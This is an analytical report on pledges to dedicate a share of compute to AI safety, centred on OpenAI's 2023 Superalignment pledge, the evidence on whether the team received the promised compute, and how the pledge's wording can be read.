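# Pledges to spend a fixed share of compute or budget on AI safety: whether they are met and how their terms are defined

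## What a share-of-spending pledge promises

A share pledge is a promise to devote a stated percentage of a resource to a stated purpose. The best-known share pledge in AI comes from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. In *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), OpenAI promised to dedicate 20 percent of the computing capacity it had secured by then, over four years, to the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people.

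Governments make the same kind of pledge about money for foreign aid and defence. Pledges in AI are more often about compute, the processing capacity used to train, test and run AI systems.

### Compute, and why researchers run short of it

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan describes compute as specialised chips together with the data centres and electricity that run them. Many of these chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs, and compute is usually measured in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one chip in use for one hour, so a thousand chips running for a day make 24,000 GPU-hours. At the end of August 2026, Runpod, a company that rents out chips, listed competitors' rates of $3.25 and $5.50 an hour for the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. At those rates, 24,000 GPU-hours would cost between $78,000 and $132,000. A new chip does more work in an hour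 than an old one, so a company with both can report one safety share in GPU-hours and a different one in dollars.

AI chips are used for training, which adjusts a model's internal settings until it performs well, and for inference, which runs the trained model, for instance to answer a customer's question. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), this distinction may stop being reliable for regulators, partly because models now gain ability from extra computation while they run. The distinction was never much help for a safety pledge, because safety researchers both train and run models. For example, OpenAI's 2023 plan included deliberately training misaligned models and then checking whether its techniques could detect the misalignment.

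For a researcher inside an AI company, compute is often scarcer than money. In its 2026 prospectus for a stock market listing, Anthropic said that all its work shares one pool of compute and that customer demand has consistently exceeded what it has, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The company links its recent results to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead, and short-term capacity typically costs it more per unit. By contrast, it held $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June 2026, after spending almost $9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the preceding six months, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*. Anthropic has an incentive to emphasize excess demand in a prospectus, which is written to attract investors, but the premium it pays for short-term capacity also suggests that compute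 is scarce.

Money does little for a research team this quarter if every chip is already assigned. Fortune editor Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that OpenAI reassessed its compute budget quarterly, and researchers who needed more in between had to request it. Jan Leike, who co-led the team at the centre of the 2023 pledge, wrote after resigning that the team had at times been "struggling for compute".

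A pledge in compute is harder to keep than the same pledge in dollars because, in the short run, the company cannot meet it from its financial reserves and has to take chips away from something else. According to Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, those chips could come from serving customers or from capabilities research, which is research and development meant to make AI systems more capable.

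### Six choices that fix the meaning of a percentage

In a share-of-spending pledge, the numerator is the spending that counts as safety work, and the denominator is the total the company measures it against. "Twenty percent for safety" has no definite meaning until someone settles what counts in the numerator, which total is the denominator, over what period the share must hold, who classifies the spending, who checks the result, and what happens if the company misses the target.

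The table applies these six questions to OpenAI's wording and to a proposed legal minimum. The minimum comes from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for US regulation by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development.

| Choice | OpenAI's pledge, 2023 | AI Futures Project's proposed floor |
|---|---|---|
| Numerator | Work on "superintelligence alignment" by one new team, with contributions from many others | Safety research that the company publishes, or compute that it donates to outside safety nonprofits |
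| Denominator | Compute secured by July 2023 | The company's compute; the floor starts at about 5 percent and rises to about 25 |
| Period | Four years, without yearly amounts | Continuous, without an averaging period |
| Who classifies | No provision | Publication replaces most classification; outside auditors rule on exceptions |
| Who checks | No provision | Third-party auditors with extensive access inside the company |
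| What follows a miss | No provision | A breach of a legal requirement; penalty left open |

OpenAI loosely answered the first three questions. It called the new team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many other teams to contribute. Under that wording, the new team's compute is only part of the numerator, so measuring that team alone gives a lower bound. The size of the numerator also depends on what counts as safety research. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan includes alignment (trying to give a model the aims its makers intended), interpretability (studying a model's inner workings) and testing, but researchers disagree about where to draw the line.

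Small changes in wording make a large difference to the denominator. The South China Morning Post reported the 2023 promise as 20 percent of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", omitting the words "to date", so readers could include capacity the company had not yet bought. In August 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reaffirmed a pledge of at least 20 percent of the company's computing resources for safety measures, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. That version covers more than superintelligence alignment and gives no date for measuring the company's total computing resources. Other proposals use research budgets as the denominator. Gan cites a 2024 call by Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

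Tom's Hardware put Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.95 billion, of which at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use. A 20 percent pledge would come to $1.79 billion if it applied to the whole bill, and $1.19 billion if it applied only to the smaller figure.

"Secured" is also ambiguous, because companies sign contracts for computing capacity long before they can use it. Anthropic's agreement with Amazon, for example, runs to April 2036 and requires Anthropic to pay a minimum regardless of how much it uses, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. A company could count all the capacity in such a contract as secured when it signs, or count only the chips already running.

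An auditor can confirm that 20 percent of a company's chip-hours are labeled "safety" while leaving the company to decide what counts as safety. A United Nations (2025) brief on verifying frontier AI lists the amount of compute, and its allocation to training or inference, among the things that inspectors can verify now or in the near future. Neither figure separates safety research from capabilities research, a distinction that Gan regards as harder to observe. The AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to publish the research done under their safety allocation. A company that used the allocation for capabilities research would then bear the full cost and give the findings to its competitors, so the auditor would mostly need to check that the work had been published. The group concedes that a company may keep its best code and methods out of experiments it has to publish, which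 makes the safety work less relevant.

As for a miss, OpenAI attached no consequence to one, which leaves damage to its reputation as the only sanction in the pledge itself.

### Promises that resemble a share pledge

A pledge of a fixed sum is easy to check, but the sum shrinks relative to the companies as they grow. In October 2023, for example, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic, together with philanthropic organisations, pledged an initial $10 million to a fund for academic research on testing AI models, according to Mobile World Live's *Heavyweights eye bolstered AI security with safety fund*. A share of current compute, by contrast, grows with the company. In Gan's scenario, where total compute doubles every six months, the amount provided by a constant 5 percent share doubles too. OpenAI's pledge is stated as a share but behaves more like a fixed sum, because the words "to date"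 limit it to 20 percent of the total as of July 2023.

A cap limits how much compute can go to other uses. The AI Futures Project pairs its 25 percent safety floor with a 70 percent floor for serving outside customers, which leaves at most 5 percent for openly declared capabilities research. The safety floor alone would allow up to 75 percent for that research. Anyone who expects a safety pledge to slow the development of more powerful models is relying on a cap, and a share pledge contains one only if it specifies where the extra safety compute will come from.

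Promising a result is different from promising a share of spending. OpenAI's announcement did both. Alongside the share, the company set a goal of solving the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years, and admitted that it might fail. The AI Futures Project would ultimately prefer a ceiling on risk, for example less than 1 percent existential risk per company per month, and treats compute shares as an imperfect proxy for it. A company could spend its full share without learning anything useful, or solve the problem with half of it. The argument for promising a share anyway is that the company controls what it spends and an outsider could in principle measure it.

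Some pledges promise a percentage of something other than spending. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'*, Anthropic said in October 2026 that it would commit 5 percent of its shares to a public benefit fund, with a further 2 percent, at the board's discretion, for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a baseline. This is a share of ownership and sets aside no compute. The company had not yet disclosed the baseline, so outsiders could not work out when the further 2 percent would fall due.

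### A budget of 100 units

A hypothetical company has 100 units of compute a year. It uses 45 to serve customers, 50 for capabilities research and 5 for safety research, the same split as in Gan's reference case. It now promises to devote 20 percent to safety over the next four years.

The easiest way to report success is relabelling, which means raising the reported share by counting existing work as safety work. Suppose that 6 of the 45 customer units already run filters that block dangerous requests, and that 9 of the 50 research units already train models to refuse them. If the company counts both as safety, it reports 5 + 6 + 9 = 20 units. The new label may be defensible, since filters do reduce harm, but the reported share rises from 5 to 20 percent without any change in how the company uses its chips.

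Now suppose the company actually shifts 15 units from capabilities research to safety research. The accounts again show 20 units, but 15 of them are now new safety work. Additionality is the question of whether the pledge caused that work. If the company had already planned to go from 5 units to 12 because customers were demanding safer products, the pledge added only 8 of the 15 new units. The accounts cannot show this because they record only what the company did, not what it would have done without the pledge. OpenAI partly addressed this by describing the new team's work as additional to its existing efforts on the safety of current models. But researchers from its previous alignment team also joined the new one, so some of the work counted toward the pledge may have existed before it.

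Back-loading means leaving most of the promised spending to the end of the period. Suppose the company has 400 units over four years and has pledged 80 of them to safety. It can spend 20 a year, or it can spend 5 in each of the first three years and 65 in the fourth. Both schedules meet the pledge, but a company that abandons it after the third year will have delivered 60 units under the even schedule and 15 under the late one. Growth makes delay easier still. If the company's total doubles every year, reaching 800 units in the fourth, but the pledge is still calculated on the original 100 a year, the final 65 units take only about 8 percent of that year's compute. OpenAI's wording allowed for such a schedule. One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team whether to expect equal yearly amounts or a percent or two at first and the bulk in the fourth year.

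A company can have an honest reason to delay safety spending. The AI Futures Project expects more capable models to be useful for alignment research, which would make later compute more productive. In Gan's model, spending early is mostly better because knowledge gained early lowers the danger at every later stage, but this result can fail if the productivity of safety research rises fast enough. Whether it is better to spend early or to wait is an empirical question that neither source settles. If a pledge set yearly minimums, a company that preferred to wait would at least have to defend its reasons in advance.

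### Four ways a pledge can turn out

The invented company has met its pledge if, after four years, safety work has received 80 of the 400 units under the terms it first announced. If safety work has received only 20 units under those terms and reaches 80 only under a definition adopted later, the company has met the pledge after redefinition. A change of terms need not be dishonest, because priorities in AI can shift over four years, but a candid report would give both figures. The company has missed the pledge if the period is over, safety work has received fewer than 80 units under the original terms, and someone with access to the records can show it. Before the deadline, a critic can point out that safety work has received only 15 units in three years, and the company can reply that it will provide the other 65 in the final year.

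The remaining outcome is that outsiders cannot tell whether the company kept its pledge, because it discloses neither the amount it devoted to safety nor the total the pledge is measured against. People inside may still know. The company's silence is weak evidence either way, since it may be hiding a miss or protecting commercial secrets. Much of the argument over OpenAI's pledge comes from this lack of disclosure. Kahn's half-dozen anonymous sources described a plain miss, judging by what one team received, but the published promise covered many teams and had three years left to run.

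## OpenAI's 20 percent pledge: the public record

### The announcement of July 5, 2023

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who would lead OpenAI's new Superalignment team, wrote the announcement of the pledge and published it on OpenAI's website in the company's name. Sutskever was a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, and Leike was its head of alignment.

OpenAI's announcement mentions the 20 percent twice, in different terms. The opening paragraph says that OpenAI was starting a new team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". A reader could reasonably conclude from this that the compute was for the team. Further down, the announcement ties the 20 percent to the problem of superintelligence alignment. On that reading, work by the many other teams OpenAI expected to contribute also counts, provided it is aimed at aligning superintelligent systems.

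Much of the later dispute is about which of these readings is right. In July 2023 OpenAI also promised the 20 percent only to superintelligence alignment, which it treated as separate from its existing safety work, such as countering misuse and disinformation.

OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system that does alignment research about as well as a person, and then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up its work. The team would therefore have needed the most compute late in the plan. This is probably OpenAI's best defence for a small allocation in the first year, although the company does not seem to have used it. The defence is only partial, because the early steps, from developing a training method to testing the resulting model, also need chips.

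According to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), Leike promoted the pledge, writing that "20% of compute is not a small amount" and that most of the previous alignment team had joined the new one.

### Two resignations and the end of the team

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, with Sutskever, a board member, voting in favor. After the staff rebelled, Sutskever said he regretted his part in the dismissal, and he left the board when Altman returned. Kahn reported that Sutskever never came back to work, although he formally remained an employee until May 2024. According to Kahn, he had no role in directing the Superalignment team after Thanksgiving, which left the team with one working leader for its last six months.

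Sutskever announced his departure in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. Leike wrote on X on May 17 that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's core priorities "for quite some time" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for several months and had sometimes been short of compute, which made its research harder and harder to do.

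Leike ran the team and posted under his own name, so these posts are the strongest testimony from 2024. But the passages that Fortune and Axios quoted give no percentage and do not mention the 2023 pledge. The Decoder went further than those passages in August 2024, writing that he had accused the company of not keeping its commitment. Even a team that had 15 percent and wanted 20 could have described itself as struggling for compute at times.

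OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company, according to Kahn. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reports that the company described this as integrating the team's work more deeply with its other research, and said the integration had begun "weeks ago". If so, OpenAI began to dissolve the team before Leike resigned, and less than a year into a four-year programme.

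Altman replied that Leike was right and that the company had "a lot more to do". In a longer post, he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called for rigorous testing and close feedback, and wrote that they were willing to delay releases over safety concerns. Kahn read the post as a shift toward testing models already under development and away from theoretical work on making future, more powerful models safe. His reading is relevant to the pledge because superintelligence alignment is mostly about those future models. Neither reply, as reported in the press, included a figure for compute.

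Axios noted that Google and Meta had also dispersed their safety teams. The companies argue that safety work should take place throughout the organisation, while critics say a dedicated team is the best way to secure resources and influence over decisions. Dispersal also makes a share pledge harder to check, because a separate team has its own compute allocation, which can be compared with the promised share. Once OpenAI had reassigned the 25 researchers, no single team's budget corresponded even roughly to the pledge.

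### What Fortune's sources agreed on

On May 21, 2024, four days after Leike's posts, Kahn reported that OpenAI had never given the team the promised compute. His half-dozen anonymous sources, all familiar with the team's work, feared losing their jobs, their vested equity (company shares they had already earned), or both. OpenAI required departing staff to sign agreements that allowed it to take back equity from anyone who criticised the company publicly. Altman said he had not known about this provision and that OpenAI had never used it.

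The agreements help explain why the sources wanted anonymity, and suggest they took some risk by talking. But readers cannot tell how many of the sources belonged to the team, or whether any had seen the company-wide compute figures.

By these accounts, the Superalignment team's regular allocation in OpenAI's quarterly compute budgets was far below 20 percent, and senior managers routinely turned down its requests for "flex" compute, the company's term for extra capacity between budgets. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

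All the sources agreed that the team never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured as of July 2023. This claim is fairly precise because it uses the same total as OpenAI's pledge, but Kahn did not publish an estimate of the share the team received, which could have been 2 percent or 10.

The sources disagreed on timing. Five said the team's difficulties with compute grew worse after the November 2023 board crisis. Sources said the team had lost Sutskever, the only member with enough political capital to argue successfully for its allocation. One source disputed this account and said the problems had been there from the beginning.

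The dissenting source agreed that there was a shortage but disputed its cause. If the trouble began in November, it could have been a side effect of a power struggle. If it began in July, OpenAI was already keeping the team short of compute within weeks or months of the announcement, while its chief scientist was leading the team. The two accounts may be compatible, since a shortage that began in July could have worsened in November. Quarterly allocations would settle the matter, but no one has published them.

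The shortage's effect on the team's research is harder to establish. The team was able to do some experimental work, since in December 2023 it published a paper on getting a less powerful AI model to control a more powerful one. One anonymous source told Kahn that the lack of compute held back more ambitious ideas. That is plausible, but no other source is cited for it, and the article does not identify the experiments that the team had to give up.

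If OpenAI never gave the team a schedule for the 20 percent, as the same source said, it is harder to argue that the company simply broke its promise, because it had not specified how much compute it owed in any given quarter. The lack of a schedule would also reflect badly on the company, because without one the team could not show that a refused request put the pledge at risk, and the executives who refused it did not have to explain how they would make up the difference later.

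### The senators' question and OpenAI's answer

On July 22, 2024, US senators Brian Schatz, Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch, Mark Warner and Angus King wrote to Altman. The first of their twelve questions was whether OpenAI planned to honor its commitment to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to AI safety research. They asked what steps it was taking if so, and what percentage it was dedicating if not. They cited the original announcement and Fortune's article in a footnote, and asked for a reply by August 13.

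The senators asked for the actual percentage only if OpenAI did not intend to honor the pledge, so the company could say it would honor the pledge without giving a number. Their paraphrase of the pledge also left out the July 2023 cut-off and replaced superintelligence alignment with "research on AI safety", a much broader category.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied to US lawmakers on July 31 that OpenAI would continue to uphold its promise to allocate 20 percent of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). His letter restored part of the cut-off by referring to the computing resources that OpenAI "had secured". He also wrote that the company had always intended the commitment to apply to safety efforts across the company, not just to one team. He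 did not say how much compute OpenAI had used toward the pledge in its first year.

Altman publicly reaffirmed the pledge the next day. In a post that NDTV reproduced, he wrote that it covered "safety efforts across the entire company" and introduced it with the words "as we said last july".

Kwon and Altman were right that OpenAI's July 2023 announcement did not reserve the compute for a single team, but it did reserve it for superintelligence alignment. "Safety efforts" could also include testing current products and filtering dangerous requests. On the published wording, the 2024 statements considerably broaden what counts toward the 20 percent. OpenAI's leadership may always have privately understood the pledge this way, but the company has not published any document from 2023 that shows it.

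OpenAI's answer also does not contradict Fortune's sources, who were describing one team's allocation. OpenAI could have given the Superalignment team very little compute and still meet the pledge by mid-2027, either by counting other teams' work or by using most of the compute later in the period. OpenAI therefore denied abandoning the pledge but did not deny that the team was short of compute.

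The loss of staff gives some reason to doubt that other teams were making up the difference. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports that a former researcher said in August 2024 that nearly half of the employees who had once focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as a person, had left OpenAI. Fewer people would probably run fewer experiments. But this is one former employee's estimate, and headcount is a poor guide to compute because a few researchers can use many chips.

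### The New Yorker's figure of 1 to 2 percent

Fortune had not specified the team's share of compute. A New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?*, gave a figure on April 6, 2026. Four people who had worked on the Superalignment team or closely with it said that the team actually got between 1 and 2 percent of the company's compute. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on OpenAI's oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The blogger thezvi quotes the passage in *OpenAI #16*.

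For the investigation as a whole, Farrow said that he and Marantz had interviewed more than 100 people, reviewed previously undisclosed internal memos, and obtained over 200 pages of documents, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*. Tech Brew identified the main documents as memos by Sutskever and notes by Dario Amodei, who worked on safety at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors.

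Little of this documentation seems to concern the compute figure. Amodei left OpenAI in 2020, so his notes predate the pledge by more than two years. Sutskever assembled his memos to persuade the board that Altman and Brockman should not run the company. Farrow and Marantz attribute the 1 to 2 percent figure to the four people and mention no budget or usage records. The figure is therefore the same kind of evidence as Fortune's, though it is more specific and comes from people closer to the team.

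The denominator is also less exact than Fortune's. "The company's compute" could mean the total in July 2023 or at some later date, when OpenAI presumably had more. If the total had doubled by then, 2 percent of it would equal 4 percent of the July 2023 total. For 2 percent to equal 20 percent of the July 2023 total, OpenAI's compute would have had to grow tenfold in the roughly ten months the team existed. The ambiguity might change the estimate by a few percentage points, but that is far too little to explain the gap.

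The age of the chips, however, could make the team's real share smaller. If the four sources were counting chips or GPU-hours, an allocation mostly on the oldest cluster would have been worth less than 1 to 2 percent of the company's actual computing capacity. The detail about older hardware comes from one researcher, who said "most" of the allocation was on it, while Tech Brew's summary puts all of it there.

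The researchers also believed that OpenAI was reserving its better hardware for work that made money. OpenAI disputes that reason for the allocation, according to the passage that thezvi quotes, but the passage contains no denial of the 1 to 2 percent figure. This may mean little, since Farrow and Marantz may have printed only part of OpenAI's response.

A conversation between Leike and Murati is potentially more damaging. Farrow and Marantz report that Leike complained to her about the compute and that she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If that is accurate, one of the executives involved in refusing the team's requests thought that OpenAI could not meet the pledge at all, even through other teams' work. This would be hard to reconcile with what Kwon told the senators. But the passage does not identify who described the conversation and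 includes no response from Murati, so it deserves less weight than the several sources who agree that the team was short of chips.

According to Farrow and Marantz, Altman had been talking in the spring of 2023 about endowing a prize for alignment research, but then began to argue for a team inside OpenAI instead. They estimate that the promised compute was potentially worth more than a billion dollars. Leike told them that the pledge "was a pretty effective retention tool". The announcement also invited machine learning researchers to apply. OpenAI could therefore benefit from the promise in 2023, when researchers were deciding whether to join or stay, regardless of how much compute it delivered by 2027.

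This is the basis of thezvi's complaint that OpenAI made a valuable promise and then "massively" broke it. People relied on the promise when making career decisions, and he thinks telling them afterwards that it was never realistic makes the breach worse. His argument is persuasive if those researchers understood the compute to be for their team, and Leike's complaint to Murati suggests that he, at least, did. But it does not show that OpenAI has broken the pledge as written.

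OpenAI's more recent statements do little to show that superintelligence alignment now receives the promised share. When the New Yorker asked to speak with researchers working on existential safety (preventing catastrophes that could end or permanently cripple humanity), a company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing", according to Tech Brew. Altman said that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". One spokesperson's confused remark is weak evidence about how a company uses its chips, though one would expect the people who answer questions about a programme on the scale promised in 2023 to be familiar with it. The 20 percent that OpenAI mentioned in August 2026 is the extra compute needed for new safety monitoring, not the share pledged in 2023 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*).

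### How well the evidence supports each claim

Some of Fortune's half-dozen sources may also be among the New Yorker's four. The sources may also share a bias, since researchers who wanted more compute, some of whom left the company unhappy, are likely to remember refusals better than approvals. Team members usually know how many chips their own team has but may have only a rough idea of the company's total.

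These problems matter much less when the reported share is a tenth of the promised one or lower than they would if the question were whether the team received 17 percent or 20. Even if a source was wrong about OpenAI's total compute by a factor of two, the share they described would still fall far short of the pledge.

OpenAI could also easily correct the figure if it were wrong. The company set compute budgets every quarter, so it presumably knows what the team received. Its commercial reasons for keeping the figure private are weak, because it disbanded the team in 2024 and a single percentage for that team would not reveal the company's total compute. Its silence makes the sources' account somewhat more credible, though it does not prove it.

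| Claim | Evidence for it | Dispute or gap | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Superalignment team received far less than 20 percent | All of Kahn's sources; four people in the New Yorker; Leike on the shortage in general | No published accounts, and no specific denial in the reports | Well supported |
| The team received 1 to 2 percent | Four people in the New Yorker | No date for the denominator; no usage records cited | Plausible as a rough size |
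| Executives routinely refused the team's requests for extra compute | Kahn's sources | McGrew and Murati did not respond | Fairly well supported |
| The shortage resulted from the November 2023 crisis | Five of Kahn's sources say that it worsened afterwards | One source says that it was there from the start | Unresolved |
| OpenAI reserved its better chips for profitable work | The researchers' belief; one account of old hardware | OpenAI disputes it | Weakly supported |
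| The pledge always covered all safety work | Kwon's letter and Altman's post | The 2023 wording refers to superintelligence alignment | Weakly supported |
| OpenAI is upholding the pledge across the company | Kwon's letter and Altman's post | No figures | Unverified |
| OpenAI has broken the pledge as written | Inference from the team's share | Other teams' work is uncounted, and the period runs to 2027 | Not established |

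The senators most needed to settle the last two claims, and both depend on the same missing numbers: how much compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and how much of it teams other than Superalignment have since used on superintelligence alignment. Former members of the Superalignment team cannot supply the second number because they would have had little reason to track other teams' usage.

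## How much compute the 20 percent wording could mean

OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment. The wording doesn't specify which total the 20 percent applies to, or whether OpenAI owed it every year or only once. The source who told Kahn that the Superalignment team never got a schedule also said there was no clear metric for calculating the 20 percent, so even a steady rate could have meant either 20 percent or 5 percent a year. If a company's compute triples every year, the most generous reading yields 40 times as much compute as the least generous.

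### Four readings of one sentence

A hypothetical company has 1 unit of compute in the first year of its pledge and triples it each year, to 3, 9 and then 27 units, for a total of 40 over four years. The tripling is illustrative, though it is close to OpenAI's own growth.

| Reading | What the company owes | Four-year total (units) | Share of all 40 units | Share of each year's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
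| Running share | 20 percent of whatever it has each year | 8 | 20% | 20%, 20%, 20%, 20% |
| Fixed slice | 20 percent of first-year capacity, every year | 0.8 | 2% | 20%, 6.7%, 2.2%, 0.7% |
| One-year budget | 20 percent of the first year's compute, in four equal parts | 0.2 | 0.5% | 5%, 1.7%, 0.6%, 0.2% |
| Late budget | The same amount, mostly in the fourth year | 0.2 | 0.5% | 1%, 0.3%, 0.1%, 0.6% |

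In the table's late budget, the company gives safety work 1 percent of its first-year capacity in each of the first three years and 17 percent in the fourth. Even in the fourth year, safety work gets well under 1 percent of the company's compute, because that compute has grown 27-fold.

The fixed slice and the one-year budget come from different meanings of "compute". If compute means chips, dedicating 20 percent of them for four years gives safety researchers the use of those chips for the whole period, which is the fixed slice. If it means a quantity of processing, such as a stock of GPU-hours, the company can allocate 20 percent of that quantity once and spread its use over four years as it likes, which is the one-year budget.

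The size of a stock of GPU-hours depends on how many hours are counted for each chip, and the second meaning, the one-year budget, counts only a year's worth. But OpenAI mostly rents its chips on long contracts and keeps them for several years, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), a methodology paper from a research group that tracks AI computing. A company that has rented 1 unit of capacity for four years has secured 4 units of processing, and 20 percent of that is 0.8, the same total as the fixed slice. The one-year budget is therefore a possible but strained reading, supported mainly by the fact that the team apparently had to consider it.

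The words "to date" count against reading the pledge as a running share of compute. If "secured" means capacity already in operation, the most natural reading is therefore a fixed slice.

### OpenAI's own growth

Real figures can now replace the tripling. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer (Friar, 2026) gave the company's computing capacity as 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Gigawatts here measure the data centres' electrical power, which stands in for the number of chips they hold. Epoch AI treats the three figures as year-end values.

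Each pledge year runs from July to July, so the figure for the end of December, halfway through, is a fair estimate of that year's average. For the fourth year, which ends in July 2027, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites outside forecasts that OpenAI will have 5 to 6 gigawatts at the end of 2026. Using the midpoint of 5.5, the four years come to 0.2, 0.6, 1.9 and 5.5 gigawatts, almost exactly the same proportions as the invented company's 1, 3, 9 and 27.

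The total is about 8.2 gigawatt-years. A gigawatt-year is one gigawatt of capacity in use for a year. A running share of 20 percent would be 1.64 gigawatt-years. The fixed slice, with the end of 2023 as its base, would be 0.16 gigawatt-years, or 2 percent of the total, and the one-year budget would be 0.04 gigawatt-years.

OpenAI appears to have rounded its figures to the nearest tenth of a gigawatt. The rounding hardly matters for 2025, but "0.2" could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25, so the fixed slice could be between about 1.5 and 2.4 percent of the four-year total. The figure also doesn't show how much compute OpenAI had in July, which was probably less than in December.

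A fixed base shrinks even faster as a share of the total when measured in computing power, because newer chips do more work for the same electricity. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, and expects that to roughly quadruple in 2026. By those estimates, the fixed slice comes to about 0.9 percent of OpenAI's computing power over the four years, and the one-year budget to about 0.2 percent.

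Each reading also has a rough dollar cost. At $2 an hour, somewhat below the H100 rental rates that Epoch AI gives for 2023 and 2024, 100,000 chips cost about $1.75 billion a year. The fixed slice would cost $350 million a year, or $1.4 billion over four years, and the one-year budget would cost $350 million in total. For the running share, actual spending is a better guide. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Twenty percent of the total for those three years alone would be $14.6 billion.

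Farrow and Marantz estimated that the promised compute was potentially worth more than a billion dollars, which fits the fixed slice much better than the running share. Their estimate is weak evidence of what OpenAI intended, since a one-year budget calculated on a larger base could also exceed a billion dollars.

### What OpenAI had "secured"

The base could well have been larger, because OpenAI had ordered capacity that it had not yet received. In episode 24 of the AI safety podcast AXRP, recorded in the month of the announcement, Leike said that "secured to date" meant everything OpenAI had access to at the time plus everything it had put in purchase orders for, and that this was "actually really a lot" (Filan, 2023).

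His definition settles one ambiguity, at least as the team's co-leader understood it, but it increases the amount of compute pledged. Suppose the invented company has 1 unit running when it makes the pledge and has already ordered the other 2 units that arrive in year two. Dedicating 20 percent of this capacity as it arrives gives safety work 0.2 units in the first year and 0.6 in each of the next three. That totals 2 units, or 5 percent of all the company's compute, compared with 2 percent when counting only the running chips.

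If OpenAI had ordered all the capacity due by year three, the total would be 4.4 units, or 11 percent. If it had ordered all four years' capacity in advance, the fixed slice would equal the running share. So someone who took the promise to mean 20 percent of everything over four years may have taken the words "to date" into account and assumed that OpenAI had already arranged most of the compute it would use.

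OpenAI has not published how much compute it had on order in July 2023, but more recent figures show how far contracted capacity can exceed delivered capacity. OpenAI announced in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that it had passed its goal of securing 10 gigawatts in the United States. This capacity consists of signed contracts, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026), and is more than five times what OpenAI had running at the end of 2025. The same month, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted 0.6 gigawatts in operation at the American sites of Stargate, OpenAI's data centre programme, and projected more than 9 by 2029.

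If OpenAI had made its pledge in the same words in April 2026, 20 percent of the compute it had secured would have been 2 gigawatts. That is slightly more than all the capacity it had running four months earlier, so it could not have delivered that amount at once. There is no evidence that the gap between secured and running compute was nearly as wide in 2023, when, by Friar's account, OpenAI relied on a single compute provider.

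That provider was Microsoft, and the terms of its investment make the 2023 base harder to determine. Albergotti (2023) reported in *OpenAI has received just a fraction of Microsoft’s $10 billion investment* that a significant portion of the money came in instalments, as purchases of cloud computing instead of cash. OpenAI could have counted all future instalments as secured, or only those it had already turned into orders for capacity. Leike's mention of purchase orders suggests the narrower count, though he was explaining the phrase in conversation, not defining it formally.

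A smaller uncertainty is whether to count the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's customers. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's published capacity probably excludes them, and estimates that they equal up to about a quarter of the capacity OpenAI controls. Including them would raise the fixed slice from 0.8 units to at most 1. OpenAI has good reason to exclude them, since it may not be able to move them to research.

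### Whether anything is due before July 2027

Four years from the announcement is July 5, 2027, and Leike also gave mid-2027 as the team's deadline. Because OpenAI set no yearly amounts, the literal wording may not require it to provide any safety compute before that date. On this reading, OpenAI would not yet have broken its pledge even if it had provided none by October 2026.

The argument works if OpenAI promised a quantity of processing, but much less well if it promised chips. A company cannot save an hour of chip time from 2023 for a safety team to use in 2027. If OpenAI was to dedicate a fifth of its 2023 chips over four years, it began to fall behind as soon as it gave those chips to other work. It could make up the loss later with newer chips, but it would still have missed the original terms. The announcement's present tense, "we are dedicating", also suggests a start in 2023.

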